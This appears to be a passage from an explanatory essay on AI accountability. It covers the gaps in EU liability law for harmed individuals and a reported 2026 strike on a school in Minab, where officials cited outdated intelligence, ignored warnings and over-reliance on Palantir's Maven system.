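The Act also relies mainly on regulators and fines, and gives Marta no right to compensation. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have helped injured people obtain evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a breach of duty caused the harm. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but people cannot claim under them for discrimination or a lost job alone. Marta would have to rely on the GDPR or national law.

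### The strike on a school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

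Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. A supplier not knowing how a customer used its model is an example of the accountability horizon that Cobbe, Veale and Singh describe.

The reported causes could all be true. Outdated intelligence could have produced a wrong target, the software could have passed it on as designed, and people could have approved it despite a warning. Palantir's statement could then be true of the software, even though relying on the software was a mistake. The military holds the records, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.
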